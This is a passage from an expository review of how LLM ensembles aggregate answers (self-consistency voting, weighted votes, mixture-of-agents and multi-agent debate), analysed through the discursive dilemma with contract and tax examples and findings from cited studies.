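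The other part of the worry is harder to dismiss. An outvoted judge still holds an opinion, but perhaps nobody holds the opinion in a discarded trace. The eleven traces may be better understood as estimating one model's probabilities, at 64% for each condition and 27% for both. These numbers are coherent, since two conditions can each be likely while their combination is unlikely. On this reading, "no" is a sensible answer, and the conflict appears only when someone turns each 64% into a plain "yes". A system avoids this conflict if it returns only the verdict, but contradicts itself if it also reports the majority view on each condition.

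A trace may also have played no part in producing the answer that follows it, as experiments on unfaithful reasoning suggest. Bahuguna's data offer some evidence that the text matters. When Qwen wrote the letter of its chosen option, it overwhelmingly preferred that letter, even in samples that disagreed with the most common answer, where the median odds against the next-best option were about 780 million to one. Bahuguna infers that the model had already committed to an answer by then and that the variation between samples probably comes from which trace it wrote. This links the answer to the preceding text, but does not show that it depends on the particular premises stated there.

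Many questions have no fixed premises, and the objection holds for them. They include much of what Wang and colleagues tested, since different traces may solve the same arithmetic problem by unrelated methods. The argument for splits applies only where a statute, a contract or something similar sets the conditions.

### Confidence-weighted votes

Plain self-consistency gives every trace one vote. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, have the model rate each of its own outputs and give more weight to those it rates highly. If *c*ᵢ is the confidence score of output *i*, its weight is

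*w*ᵢ = exp(*c*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*c*ⱼ/*T*),

and the ensemble returns the answer with the largest total weight. The setting *T* determines how much confidence counts. When *T* is very large, all votes are nearly equal, and when it is close to zero, the single most confident trace decides. In tests on nine models and four benchmarks, ten weighted samples were as accurate as 18.6 unweighted ones on average.

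This is still conclusion-based voting, because each weight belongs to a whole trace and the premises never enter the count. But weighting can change whether there is a split. If each of the three "yes" traces in the tax example has a weight of 2 and every other trace has a weight of 1, "no" still wins, by 8 to 6. Applying the same weights to the premises increases the majority for each condition to 10 to 4, which sharpens the conflict. If the "yes" traces have a weight of 3 instead, "yes" wins by 9 to 8 and the split disappears. The split can also disappear because a premise loses its majority. If the four traces that accept only P have a weight of 3 and the rest have a weight of 1, the verdict stays "no", and the weighted vote now rejects Q by 12 to 7.

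Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, cut each trace off three quarters of the way through, have the model finish it again, and give more weight to answers that reappear. This avoids asking the model for a rating. On a set of olympiad science problems, one model reproduced 66.0% of its correct answers and 22.3% of its wrong ones. For questions with two possible answers, they prove that the weighted vote converges on the correct answer if the model's probability of giving that answer exceeds *r*_W/(*r*_C + *r*_W), where *r*_C and *r*_W are the reproduction rates for correct and wrong answers. Plain voting needs a probability above one half.

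With the rates just given, the threshold would be about 25%. If "yes" were correct in the tax example, its 27% would be just enough to win, and the split would disappear. If "no" were correct, "no" would win by more than before and the split would remain. The weights favor answers that are likely to be correct, whether or not they agree with the premise majorities.

Weights seldom make this much difference in practice. Althoubi tried seven confidence-based weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations significantly beat plain voting. Weighted and plain votes agreed in 98.5% of cases. Taubenfeld and colleagues did find a significant improvement, but the average relative gain in accuracy with ten samples was only 1.1%, so the two results are similar. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that, for some questions, no number of samples makes weighted voting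 reliable, even with accurate scores. If weights have as little effect on questions with fixed premises, they will leave nearly all splits unchanged. Methods that weight individual reasoning steps, such as the system Parulekar and colleagues built, come closer to a vote on the premises.

### Letting the model judge consistency

Counting votes requires answers that a program can match exactly, which rules out summaries and other free-form text. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) instead show the model all the sampled responses and ask it to select the most consistent one. The input includes the reasoning traces, so the reasons can affect the result. In one example, the responses are all different lists of names, and the model selects the list whose names appear most often in the others. This is closer to voting on individual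 names than on whole lists.

The outcome in the tax example would depend on which parts the model compared. A trace that accepts both conditions shares its judgment on P with seven traces (counting itself), its judgment on Q with seven and its verdict with three, for a total of 17. A trace that accepts only P scores 7, 4 and 8, or 19 in total, and so does one that accepts only Q. A "no" trace is the most typical if the verdict counts, but a "yes" trace wins by 14 to 11 if only the two conditions count. Chen and colleagues' general instruction to pick the most consistent response does not specify which comparison the model should make.

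Endriss and Grandi, in *Binary Aggregation by Selection of the Most Representative Voters*, study similar voting rules, which select the most representative voter and adopt that voter's answers to every question. If those answers are consistent, so is the result. In the tax example, such a rule might return a "no" trace together with its reasons. The verdict would still conflict with the premise majorities, but the ensemble would have one coherent position, which includes rejecting a condition that seven of the eleven traces accept.

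On mathematics problems, Chen and colleagues' method gave much the same results as an ordinary vote. With eight samples from Google's PaLM 2-L, it scored 90.2% on GSM8K, compared with 90.4% for plain self-consistency, and the two methods usually selected the same answer. They agreed less often with sixteen samples, which Chen and colleagues attribute partly to the model's imperfect counting. Each problem has a single numerical answer, so the experiments do not show what the model would select when the most common verdict is not the one that the most common reasons support.

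## Mixture-of-agents: one model combines the others' answers

In self-consistency, a short program counts the final answers. In a mixture-of-agents system, a language model reads the other models' answers and writes a new one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, introduced the method, which works in layers:

1. Several models, the proposers, answer the question independently.
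2. Each model in the next layer reads the question and all the answers from the layer before, then writes its own answer. Further layers repeat this step.
3. In the last layer, a single model, the aggregator, writes the output.

If *x*₁ is the question and *A*ᵢ,ⱼ is model *j* in layer *i*, the next layer receives the text

*x*ᵢ₊₁ = ⊕ⱼ [*A*ᵢ,ⱼ(*x*ᵢ)] + *x*₁.

Here + joins two texts, and ⊕ lists the answers under a fixed instruction to synthesize them into a single response, evaluate them critically because some may be wrong, and not simply replicate them. The formula doesn't count matching answers, so this is not voting unless the aggregator in effect picks the most common answer.

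In 2024, six open models arranged in three layers scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how often a GPT-4-based evaluator prefers a system's responses to GPT-4's own. The previous leader, GPT-4o, scored 57.5%. Results were clearly worse when Wang and colleagues had the aggregator pick one proposer's answer instead of writing a new one, which suggests that the aggregator normally does more than select one of the answers.

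### The three judges as proposers

Suppose three proposers answer as the three judges did. Proposer 1 accepts both the contract and the breach, proposer 2 denies only the breach, and proposer 3 denies only the contract. The aggregator might follow the majority verdict, follow the best-supported premises, or adopt one proposer's whole answer.

| Aggregator's behavior | Output | Conflicts with the premise majorities? | Conflicts with the verdict majority? |
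|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the verdicts | Not liable | Yes | No |
| Follows the premises | Liable | No | Yes |
| Adopts proposer 1's answer | Liable | No | Yes |
| Adopts proposer 2's answer | Not liable (no breach) | Yes | No |
| Adopts proposer 3's answer | Not liable (no contract) | Yes | No |

Every "not liable" output is a split. With this profile, the output's verdict always agrees with one of the two majorities, because one supports "liable" and the other supports "not liable". With other profiles, the verdict can conflict with both. If two proposers accept both conditions and the third denies the breach, an aggregator that adopts the third answer contradicts the majority on the breach and on liability.

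The aggregator could reach "liable" by weighing the premises or by copying proposer 1, and the verdict alone does not show which it did. The wording of the instruction may make some behaviors more likely. The original wording discourages copying, while the version that Parulekar and colleagues adapted as a baseline for their own system explicitly allows the aggregator to agree with one of the responses.

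### A coherent answer that hides the disagreement

A two-to-one vote tally shows that the members disagreed, and their traces show why. A mixture-of-agents system returns a single text with its own reasons, which can hide the disagreement. Suppose two of the three proposers answer that the defendant breached the contract, but the aggregator writes that the contract was valid, that the defendant did not breach it, and that the defendant is therefore not liable. This reasoning follows the connecting rule, so a reader who checks its logic will find no error and won't learn that most of the proposers found a breach.

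Denying the contract instead would not help, because two proposers accept that condition too. The aggregator could even reject both conditions, which no proposer does. To defend "not liable" without contradicting the majority on either condition, it would have to say that at least one condition fails without saying which. Proposers 2 and 3 would both agree with that, but it is an odd way to explain a ruling.

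Synthesis can also combine reasons that their supporters consider incompatible. In the program where one member blames only line 12, another blames only line 40 and a third finds no bug, an aggregator that tries to use every answer might report both bugs, although no member believes in both.

Additional layers can remove the disagreement from the intermediate answers too. If all three models in a second layer read the judges' profile and settle on "valid contract, no breach, not liable", the aggregator receives three matching answers. The disagreement then appears only in the first layer's answers. Developers can still find it if they save those answers, but users can't because they see only the final output.

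### How often aggregators overrule the majority

In *Compute as Teacher*, Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2025) had small models answer 500 competition mathematics problems eight times each and then combine the eight answers into one. This is a mixture-of-agents system with one model in every role. Qwen 3 4B's combined answer differed from the majority vote on 4.8% of problems and was right in 86.3% of those cases. Gemma 3 4B's differed on 7.4% and was right in 81.5% of those cases. On about 1% of problems, the combined answer was correct although all eight originals were wrong, so no vote among them could have produced it. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes similar cases, and others in which its aggregator used the majority vote as one clue among several.

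These aggregators agreed with the verdict majority more than 90% of the time, but the majority is often right, so a careful reader who wasn't counting verdicts would usually agree with it too. The cases where they disagreed with the majority are more informative. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) calls a change from a wrong answer to a right one a rescue and the reverse a regression. With *R* rescues and *D* regressions in *N* cases, accuracy changes by (*R* − *D*)/*N*. Qwen's aggregator made about 4.1 rescues and at most 0.7 regressions per 100 problems, which fits the reported accuracies of 85% for synthesis and 81% for voting.

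Aggregators do much worse when the majority is wrong. *PoTRE* (Kankariya and Arık, 2026) tested four agents with different reasoning strategies on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering many academic fields. Another call to the same model then combined their answers and reasoning. When one agent was right but more agents agreed on a wrong answer, the aggregator gave the right answer 41% of the time with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 33% with Gemini 3 Flash, 30% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 22% with DeepSeek V3.2.

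A majority vote would get none of these questions right, so Kankariya and Arık conclude that the aggregator evaluates the reasoning rather than just counting answers. But picking one of the four answers at random would be right 25% of the time. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the aggregators, because random picking would also discard many correct majorities on other questions. The degree of unfairness depends on how many correct majorities the aggregators overturned, but the reported accuracy gains of 2.1 to 2.4 points include only the questions where the aggregator was right and the majority was wrong.

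The results were weakest when all four agents disagreed. The right answer was among the four on 20.7% of these questions, but the aggregator's accuracy was 5.8%, about what picking one of the four at random would give. These may have been the hardest questions. Still, an aggregator that could reliably recognize a good argument should be able to pick the right answer even when only one agent gives it.

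Some aggregators overrule majorities that they should have followed. In *DiscernBench* (2026), three specialist agents recommended how to handle a case, and a language model made the final decision. The model generally made more unnecessary escalations than a majority vote of the same specialists would have. In one routine case, it gave a single concern more weight than two recommendations to cooperate. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite problem. Over repeated rounds of discussion, a moderator drifted toward the majority view even when it had initially opposed that view, and the views of expert minorities did not prevail.

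Training can change how an aggregator treats majorities. *The Majority is not always right* tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model that combined eight answers to each problem from four mathematics contests. Before it was trained to aggregate, the model beat plain voting on two contests and lost on the other two. The researchers then trained it on both cases where the majority was right and cases where it was wrong. The trained model beat voting on all four contests, by 2.8 to 5.4 points, and gained most when the most common answer appeared only a few times among the eight.

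### Frequency, order and length

An aggregator can respond to the number of matching answers even when it isn't told to count them. Kim tested this in *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (2026), with GPT-5.6 Luna as the aggregator. On 197 questions with conflicting candidate answers, changing only how many times an answer appeared shifted accuracy by 8.1 points.

Kim also compared showing one answer three times with showing it once beside two empty slots. Repetition lowered accuracy by 6.3 points when weaker models supplied the answers and raised it by 3.3 points when stronger ones did. A copy adds no new argument, so these aggregators were responding to more than the quality of the reasons. However, in the main tests the aggregator received final answers without explanations, which may have made repetition more influential.

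The order of the answers can matter too. In *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave an aggregator answers from five proposers, ordered by the proposers' accuracy. Putting the most accurate proposer's answer last instead of first raised the aggregator's accuracy from 50.0% to 52.4% on mathematics problems, with similar gains on two other benchmarks. In the three-judge case, an aggregator with this bias might adopt the last judge's answer, whichever judge that was. The models in these tests did not reason step by step, and *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that position effects nearly disappear when models reason at length before answering.

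The evidence that models favor longer answers comes from models acting as judges, not as aggregators. *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (2025) compared answers of about 200 tokens (words or word fragments) with similar core content. Adding 25 tokens to an answer could open a gap of more than 50% in win rates in its favor. If aggregators share this bias, one proposer's long explanation of why there was no breach could outweigh one-sentence answers from two others that there was.

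### Different models or one model repeated

Wang and colleagues found that six different models scored higher as proposers than six samples from one model, 61.3% to 56.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, got the opposite result when they sampled the strongest proposer six times. This scored 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for the mixture. They suspect that Wang and colleagues had repeated a weaker model. On three other benchmarks, repeating the best model for each task beat all 13 mixtures they tried, though this requires knowing in advance which model is best.

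Later results depend on the task. Zhang and colleagues compared using different models as proposers with using five differently prompted copies of the most accurate model. The different models scored higher on mathematics problems (58.0% versus 34.9%) but lower on causal reasoning questions (75.7% versus 78.6%). In *The Interaction Tax* (2026), diverse proposals improved results with each of three aggregator models, but the estimated effect of synthesis itself was close to zero.

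Whether the proposed answers come from one model or several affects where disagreement about the premises comes from. Repeated samples from one model vary according to that model's own probabilities, as in self-consistency. Different models may disagree about a premise even when each gives the same answer every time. Li and colleagues found that performance usually peaked with high-quality proposers and relatively little diversity. Such a system may have fewer splits over premises that the combined answer could obscure, but Li and colleagues measured the diversity of whole outputs, not of judgments on premises.

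### Does reading the reasons make it premise-based?

One could object that mixture-of-agents does not belong with conclusion-based voting. The aggregator reads the traces, so it can detect that two proposers accept that there was a contract and two accept that there was a breach. On this view, mixture-of-agents is in effect a premise-based procedure.

Access to the reasons makes this possible but does not ensure it. A premise-based vote follows the majority on each premise, however good or bad the arguments are. Suppose two proposers assert that there was a breach, while the third quotes a clause that permits what the defendant did. The result of a premise-based vote is a breach, but a good reader would side with the third proposer. An aggregator that weighs arguments well is therefore more like a fourth judge who has read the other three opinions than like either kind of vote, and it may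 depart from the majority on a premise because the minority's argument is better.

It is also unclear whether ordinary aggregators make much use of the proposers' reasons. When Kim added the proposers' full explanations to their answers, the advantage of several different candidates over one repeated candidate did not clearly increase on either of two benchmarks. The estimates were imprecise. The questions also had short factual answers, so explanations might matter more in a legal case.

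More directed reading of the traces seems to help. The system in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* examines the points where traces diverge to determine which side is right, rather than which has more support. When the majority was wrong and a minority was right, it recovered the correct answer in 65% of cases on grade-school mathematics and 82% on a set of competition problems. A general-purpose model judge did substantially worse.

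A direct test would change the premises while keeping every proposer's verdict the same. In the three-judge profile, an experimenter could rewrite proposer 3's trace to state that there was a contract but no breach. The verdicts would still be one "liable" and two "not liable", but a majority of proposers would now reject the claim of breach.

| Aggregator's behavior | Original profile | After the change |
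|---|---|---|
| Follows the verdicts | Not liable | Not liable |
| Follows the premises | Liable | Not liable |
| Always adopts proposer 1's answer | Liable | Liable |
| Always adopts proposer 2's answer | Not liable | Not liable |

Only an aggregator that follows the premises changes its output. To distinguish the first row from the last, the experimenter could make proposer 3 accept both conditions and answer "liable". An aggregator that follows the verdicts would then switch to "liable", while one that copies proposer 2 would not. Shuffling the traces and equalizing their lengths would help rule out effects of order and length.

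The aggregator could still distort the result if it recognizes the case or can work out the answer itself, because it may then return "liable" regardless of the proposers' reports. To avoid this, the experimenter could use an invented dispute in which those reports are the only evidence, with equally detailed support for every judgment. If the output followed the premise majorities across many such profiles, the objection would hold for that aggregator, though a different model or instruction could give a different result.

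## Multi-agent debate: whether exchanging reasons removes the conflict

In multi-agent debate, the members of an ensemble read one another's answers and reasoning, revise their own, and then vote. Every member reads and keeps its vote, whereas a mixture-of-agents system leaves the reading to an aggregator. A judge who thinks there was no breach might read a good argument that there was one and change their mind, which could remove the conflict between the verdict and the reasons before the vote.

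Most of the studies below use a version of the protocol that Yilun Du and colleagues introduced in 2023. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, describe three stages:

1. Each member answers the question independently and explains its reasoning.
2. Each member receives the question, its own last response and the other members' last responses. The prompt tells it to treat the others' reasoning as additional advice, examine all the solutions and give an updated answer. This step repeats for a fixed number of rounds.
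3. The system takes a majority vote on the final answers.

If *q* is the question and *g*ᵢ,ₜ is the response of member *i* in round *t*, then

*g*ᵢ,ₜ ~ *l*ᵢ(*q*, {*g*ⱼ,ₜ₋₁ : *j* ≠ *i*}, *g*ᵢ,ₜ₋₁),

where *l*ᵢ is the language model behind member *i* and ~ means that the response is a random sample from it. Reasons enter this formula, because each response includes a trace. They do not enter the vote, which uses only the last answer in each response. Debate therefore ends in conclusion-based voting, just as self-consistency does, and a reason can affect the result only by changing some member's answer along the way.

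According to *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025), most multi-agent debate systems reach a final answer by majority vote, a judge or consensus. The review defines consensus as a situation where no one disagrees with the proposed solution, so agents can reach consensus even if they support the solution for different reasons.

### Two endings for the three judges

Suppose the three judges from the contract case debate before they vote. Each cell gives one judge's answers on the contract, the breach and liability, in that order.

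| | Before the debate | Ending 1: members adopt the majority's premises | Ending 2: member 1 adopts the majority's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, no |
| Member 2 | yes, no, no | yes, yes, yes | yes, no, no |
| Member 3 | no, yes, no | yes, yes, yes | no, yes, no |
| Majority on the premises | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, yes |
| Ensemble's verdict | no | yes | no |

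In the first ending, member 2 sees that both of the others find a breach and comes to agree, and member 3 does the same about the contract. Both then apply the connecting rule, and the vote changes from 2–1 against liability to 3–0 in favor. A premise-based vote on the original profile would have produced the same verdict.

In the second ending, member 1 sees that it is alone in its verdict and switches to "not liable" without reconsidering the contract or the breach. The ensemble is now unanimous, although a majority still accepts each premise. The conflict between the premises and the verdict remains, but it is harder to see because no member dissents. Member 1 is also now inconsistent, since it accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Recalculating its verdict from its premises would restore its dissent, but the majority would still answer "not liable".

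Member 1 could also give in to the "not liable" verdict and then change a premise to match, for instance by denying the breach. A majority would then deny the breach, and "not liable" would follow from the majority judgments on the premises. The conflict can therefore disappear when either the verdict or the premises change to fit the other.

A debate can even create a conflict between the majority's views on the premises and its view on the conclusion. Suppose members 1 and 2 start by accepting the contract, the breach and liability, while member 3 accepts only the contract. During the debate, member 2 rereads the contract, finds a flaw and therefore rejects both the contract and liability, but no other views change. The ensemble now has two votes for the contract, two for the breach and two against liability, although no member has reasoned badly.

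List (2011), in *Group communication and the transformation of judgments*, studies what discussion can do to a profile. He proves that nobody ever changes their mind if a discussion meets five conditions:

- It can start from any profile of rational judgments.
- Everyone's judgments are still rational afterwards.
- If the members agree on every proposition beforehand, they still do afterwards.
- Members do not always ignore their earlier judgments.
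- The discussion deals with one proposition at a time.

List thinks the last condition is usually the one to give up, and the example of the three judges shows why. If each judge defers to the majority on each proposition separately, all three end up believing that the contract was valid and the defendant breached it, but that the defendant is not liable. Every judge now holds the contradiction that was only in the majority tally before the discussion. The first ending avoids this because the members defer only on the premises and work out the verdict for themselves.

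Treating connected propositions together gives members an incentive to misreport their views. To prevent a finding of liability, member 2 can falsely deny that there was a contract, in addition to denying the breach. The members then vote two to one that there was no contract, and those who defer to the majority on the premises will conclude that the defendant is not liable.

### Agreement without shared reasoning

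In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang (2026) tested whether members that agree after a debate also share their reasoning. Three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B answered 500 four-option medical licensing questions from MedQA-USMLE and 499 questions from MedThink-Bench, which have three to ten options and include reasoning steps written by experts. Each copy answered alone, read the other two responses and answered again. In a control condition, three copies voted without an exchange.

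Wang and Yang illustrate the problem with an invented case. Three agents all recommend atropine for a patient whose slow heartbeat is causing symptoms. One attributes the drug's effect to stimulating β₁ receptors, another to blocking M₂ receptors, and the third to inhibiting the enzyme acetylcholinesterase. The three explanations exclude one another, so each has one supporter and two opponents. If the recommendation depended on at least one of the three mechanisms being correct, the agents would be split like List's legislators. But a doctor may choose atropine because a guideline recommends it, and then the mechanism is not a premise for the recommendation.

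To score real debates, Wang and Yang's program takes the members that gave the majority answer and divides their traces into steps. It compares each step *r* in one trace with each step *s* in another:

- align(*r*, *s*) = −1 if a model trained to detect contradictions puts the probability of one above 0.7
- align(*r*, *s*) = cos(*e*ᵣ, *e*ₛ) otherwise

Here *e*ᵣ and *e*ₛ are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the two steps, and the cosine is close to 1 when the meanings are similar. The program takes each step's best score against the other trace, averages these scores in both directions and over all pairs of agreeing members, then rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. The contradiction rate is the share of steps whose best match still contradicts them. A conflicting premise can therefore go uncounted if a different step in the other trace resembles it.

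| | Contradiction rate | Similarity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, before debate | 10.4% | 0.801 | 0.895 |
| MedQA, after debate | 3.5% | 0.787 | 0.892 |
| MedQA, after structured debate | 9.8% | 0.912 | 0.952 |
| MedThink, before debate | 14.4% | 0.801 | 0.896 |
| MedThink, after debate | 5.4% | 0.769 | 0.881 |
| MedThink, after structured debate | 12.7% | 0.914 | 0.953 |

After an ordinary debate, members contradicted each other less, but their reasoning was also less similar. Wang and Yang call this the consistency illusion and attribute it to members dropping disputed statements without replacing them with shared ones. The effect varied a lot. Compared with independent voting, the combined score was lower by 0.08 standard deviations on MedQA (indistinguishable from zero) and by 0.30 on MedThink. In a smaller test with Llama 3.3 70B on 100 MedThink questions, it was lower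 by 1.32.

The fall in contradictions is uncertain because it depends on how excluded questions are counted. The program can score a question only if at least two members agree, and it excluded 15.2% of MedQA questions and 14.2% of MedThink questions after the debate, up from 0.4% and 5.6% before. Under the extreme assumption that every excluded question was fully contradictory, the contradiction rates would be 18.2% and 18.8%, higher than the 10.8% and 16.1% for independent voting. When Wang and Yang gave the excluded questions the independent voters' average, the rates stayed low, at 4.6% and 6.9%. The extreme assumption is a weak check on the drop in the combined score, because it assumes poor alignment on the excluded questions and so can only make the drop larger.

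A separate comparison with the experts' reasoning also suggests that debate loses content. On MedThink, independent members covered 88.8% of the experts' points, while debating members covered 80.2%. Debate left accuracy almost unchanged on both benchmarks.

### Requiring claims, grounds and stances

Wang and Yang also tested a structured version, the Grounded Debate Protocol. Each member must break its reasoning into claims and give a ground for each, such as a named medical fact or guideline. In the debate round, it must also agree with, disagree with or extend the other members' claims. A member that disagrees must give its own ground, and it may change its answer only if it sees a more convincing ground or finds an error in its reasoning.

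This raised the combined score by 1.43 standard deviations on MedQA and 1.62 on MedThink, compared with ordinary debate. The share of excluded questions fell to 0.4% on both benchmarks, and coverage of the experts' points recovered to 85.6%. Accuracy was 2.4 to 4 points lower than after ordinary debate in all three tests, though none of these differences was statistically significant.

Wang and Yang examined the 50 correct answers with the lowest alignment in each condition. After ordinary debate, members relied on conflicting facts in two of these cases on MedQA and one on MedThink, compared with 12 and 15, respectively, after structured debate. Wang and Yang infer that the structured format exposes contradictions that vague prose would hide.

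Some of the gain in similarity may come from members repeating each other's claims to respond to them. The labels "claim", "ground" and "stance" explain little of the gain, since removing them from the text reduced it by only 6% to 10%. The score is also coarse. In a validation sample, pairs of members that gave different answers still scored between 0.83 and 0.95 because they used much the same medical vocabulary.

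*The Consistency Illusion* measures alignment among members that agree on the conclusion, and it does not count splits. Its score uses no list of premises or connecting rule and leaves out anyone who lost the vote. In the three-judge case before the debate, the score would compare only members 2 and 3, who contradict each other about both the contract and the breach. It would leave out member 1, whose judgments give both premises their majority.

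Structured debate could nevertheless make splits easier to count. If the claims are "the contract was valid" and "the defendant breached it", and the protocol makes every member take a stance on both, those stances are close to votes on the premises. *From Debate to Deliberation* (2026) proposes another procedure, which ends with a record of the chosen option, the remaining objections, a minority report and the conditions for reopening the question. Unlike a bare verdict, this record would preserve member 1's dissent.

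### Why debate may leave accuracy unchanged

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) offer a mathematical explanation of why debate often fails to improve answers. In their model, each member keeps a count for each possible answer, which represents how strongly it believes that answer. To respond, it draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with those counts as parameters, then picks an answer at random using those probabilities. Averaged over these draws, the chance that it gives a particular answer is that answer's share of its total count. After each round, the member adds one to an answer's count for every member that gave that answer, including itself.

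Suppose a member has one unit for "liable" and one for "not liable". It sees one "liable" and two "not liable" answers, so it now has two units for the first and three for the second, and its chance of answering "liable" falls from 50% to 40%. In another debate the draw might have gone the other way. Choi and colleagues prove that these movements cancel out on average. Let *S* be a member's total units, *p* its probability of giving the correct answer, and *n* the number of answers it sees. It starts with *Sp* units for the correct answer. If the members it hears have the same average probability *p*, it can expect to add *np* more, so its expected probability after the round is

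(*Sp* + *np*) / (*S* + *n*) = *p*.

A martingale is a process whose expected next value always equals its current value. The result holds, for example, when all members start with the same beliefs and see one another's answers. It can fail when members see only their neighbors' answers, as when they are arranged in a line or a ring.

The result concerns the accuracy of a single member, not of the vote. If three members are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 64.8% of the time. If debate makes them always agree but leaves each one right 60% of the time, the vote is also right only 60% of the time. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, found that in long debates three copies of a model ended up worth roughly one independent opinion.

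Choi and colleagues' experiments fit their theory fairly well. They tested five-member ensembles on seven benchmarks, and the members' average accuracy barely changed from round to round. With Qwen2.5-7B, a simple vote on the first answers averaged 76.9%, while the best of nine debate setups averaged 73.8%. Much of that gap came from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and no debate setup exceeded 84%. With Llama3.1-8B, voting averaged 72.4% and the best debate setup averaged 69.9%. Debate did better than voting on some tasks, including professional medicine with Qwen.

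The theory leaves out the reasons that members exchange in a debate. Members in the model update only on how many people gave each answer, so "not liable, because there was no contract" and "not liable, because there was no breach" have the same effect. Such a member could never reach the first ending, which requires it to learn something about a premise. The theorem therefore shows what happens if reasons make no difference, but it cannot establish that assumption. Flat accuracy is compatible with the assumption, but it would also result if good arguments corrected about as many answers as bad arguments made wrong.

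Under one of the improvements Choi and colleagues propose, a member whose answer matches the majority keeps its response in the next round. With Qwen and two rounds of debate, this rule raised average accuracy from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below a simple vote. In the three-judge case, members 2 and 3 would have to keep their responses and only member 1 could change, so the first ending would be impossible. The rule protects the majority's verdict even when the majority's premises count against it.

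### How often members give in

At the start of the debate, no other member shares Member 1's verdict. Wynn and colleagues found that members were most likely to abandon a correct answer in this position. They tested ten groups of three, using different combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. On commonsense questions, every group did worse after two rounds of debate than with a vote on its first answers, by up to 8 points. Results on the other two benchmarks were mixed. Six of the ten groups improved on grade-school mathematics, while one group lost 12 points on general-knowledge questions.

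Members changed their answers from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Wynn and colleagues tried to discourage this by telling them they would earn a payoff for each correct answer. The instruction did not significantly reduce changes from right to wrong, and in many cases they increased.

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) used larger groups and stronger controls. Ten copies of one model answered hard mathematics or science questions and then revised their answers twice. In one condition they read each other's reasoning (debate), in another they reread only their own (self-correction), and in a third they read reasoning about unrelated problems. On the science questions, copies of Qwen2.5-7B gave the most common answer from the previous round 85.5% of the time. This alone does not prove deference, since the most common answer is often right. Stronger evidence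 is that debate raised the share of members agreeing on an answer from 81.7% to 90.1%, but its accuracy was 60.7%, against 66.7% for self-correction.

On the mathematics questions, Qwen scored 58.8% after reading relevant reasoning from other members and 63.2% after reading reasoning about unrelated problems. If the members had used each other's arguments well, the relevant reasoning should have helped more. Bertalanič and Fortuna point out that the unrelated reasoning may have contained useful arithmetic, so it was not a pure placebo.

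Debating groups also discarded correct answers. With Ministral-3-8B on mathematics, at least one member had the right answer 53.0% of the time, but the group returned it only 20.7% of the time. Conformity does not explain this case well, because agreement fell during debate. Response length limits may have contributed, since they made many of the same model's answers unreadable in a pilot test on the science questions. All the main results come from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, none of them trained for extended reasoning. In a preliminary test with a 32-billion-parameter model, members gave the most common answer even more often, 95.4% of the time.

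People also conform, so it is useful to compare LLM groups with human ones. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, replayed 100 recorded discussions of the Wason selection task, in which people see four cards and decide which ones to turn over to test a rule about letters and numbers. Shao created one agent for each participant and gave it that person's pre-discussion answer. The agents ran on one DeepSeek model, in either chat or reasoning mode.

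About a fifth of the human participants never posted a message, which makes a direct comparison with the agents misleading. Shao therefore looked separately at the 45 groups in which everyone had posted. In 51.1% of these groups, everyone ended with the same answer. The agents did so 85.2% of the time in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode.

Agents can agree because they influence each other or because they solve the problem in the same way. In Shao's experiment, chat-mode groups reached full agreement 31.0% of the time when agents could not see each other's messages and 87.0% of the time when they could. Seeing the messages also raised agreement on a wrong answer from 4.7% to 32.0% of groups. In reasoning mode, agents agreed 91.0% of the time without seeing any messages, so most of their agreement did not depend on the exchange.

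Agreement also did not reliably mean that the agents were right. Shao replaced the letters and numbers with neutral words such as "maple" and "lantern" while keeping the logic the same. Groups in reasoning mode still agreed 98.7% of the time, but 74.0% of all groups now agreed on a wrong answer. The pattern may not extend to questions without a correct answer. In a small test based on a classroom discussion of AI in hiring, with five groups and 20 people, the agents held on to their opinions more than the people did.

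### Whether members come to share premises or only answers

The evidence suggests that ordinary debate aligns members' answers more reliably than it aligns their premises, but members do not simply adopt the most common answer. Batra and colleagues separated the answers in other members' messages from the reasoning and found that the reasoning generally had more influence. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) examined debates on logic problems and used another model to rate the arguments. Members that followed highly rated arguments were more likely to reach correct answers, and successful debates often depended on a minority's reasons overturning a wrong consensus. The first ending requires this kind of persuasion. However, good arguments also tend to accompany right answers, so the ratings do not prove that the arguments caused the corrections.

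Shao's results for the reasoning mode are similar. On the original card task, 85.6% of the agents' changes of mind moved toward the logically correct cards, and 37.5% moved toward the current majority (a change can count as both). In chat mode, the figures were 54.8% and 40.5%. However, the agents may have been recalling a familiar puzzle, which is plausible given the errors on the reworded version.

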